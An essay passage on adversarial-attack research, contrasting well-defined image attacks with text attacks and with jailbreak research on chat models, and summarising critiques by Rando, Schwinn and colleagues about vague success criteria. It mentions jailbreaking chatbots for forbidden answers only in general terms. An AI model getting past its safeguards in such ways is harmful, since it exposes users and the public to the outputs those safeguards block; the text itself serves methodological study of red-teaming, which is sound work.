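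Text research never had a rule as simple as the one for images, because the usual measures of distance between images don't carry over to text. Even the leading attacks on text models did not share a definition of success, according to TextAttack's *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints*, which reproduces the abstract of the study by Morris and colleagues. *TextAttack*'s developers also complained that researchers tested their attacks on different data and models, which made fair comparisons difficult. Shaw and colleagues still found no universal benchmark for text in 2025, though they mention projects that try to provide one, such as Adversarial GLUE from 2021.

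The lack of a common measure may be the best explanation for why attacks on text drew fewer researchers than attacks on images, because it is one of the few clear differences between the two fields. This is an inference from how the fields developed. Text research also started several years later, and nobody knows how many more people would have worked on it if a good benchmark had existed in 2017.

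Rando and colleagues make the opposite complaint about research since ChatGPT. They argue that adversarial research used to have well-defined problems, such as making an image classifier fail by changing each pixel by no more than 8/255 of its range. Researchers had not solved even these problems after a decade of work. They have now moved on to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate:

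- "Harmful" has no formal definition.
- Attackers may write anything, so it is unclear what counts as a discovery. A prompt that asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence may succeed but reveals no new weakness.
- Some studies also let the attacker retrain the model, which would make an attack on an image classifier trivial.
- Companies change their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a result.

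Schwinn and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions. They add that researchers have lost a useful check on their experiments. An attacker who may change an image in any way should always be able to fool a classifier, for instance by replacing the whole picture, so if an unlimited attack failed, researchers knew that something was wrong with the test. This check doesn't work for chat models, because automated attacks on them may fail even without limits.

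Calling the old problems well defined is more accurate for images than for text. Researchers who swapped words in film reviews disagreed about what counted as success and had no obvious attacker in mind. Jailbreak researchers still disagree about what counts as success, but they have obvious attackers to study, because many people try to get forbidden answers from chatbots. The growth of jailbreak research since 2022 suggests that a field can expand without a clear measure of success if its problem is easy to see.

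Rando and colleagues also discuss a more favourable view, that the new problems are harder because researchers have finally turned to real security. On this view, small changes to images were always a simplified exercise, and researchers could invent similar exercises for chat models but have mostly chosen not to. Rando and colleagues accept that showing an attack on a vaguely defined problem can be valuable when the potential harm is clear and immediate, but for scientific understanding they recommend narrower problems that researchers can measure.

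They therefore ask researchers to state in each paper whether they aim to expose a real weakness or to improve understanding. Gilmer and colleagues made a similar request in 2018, when most of the attacks were on images. Chen and colleagues repeated it for research on text attacks shortly before ChatGPT appeared.
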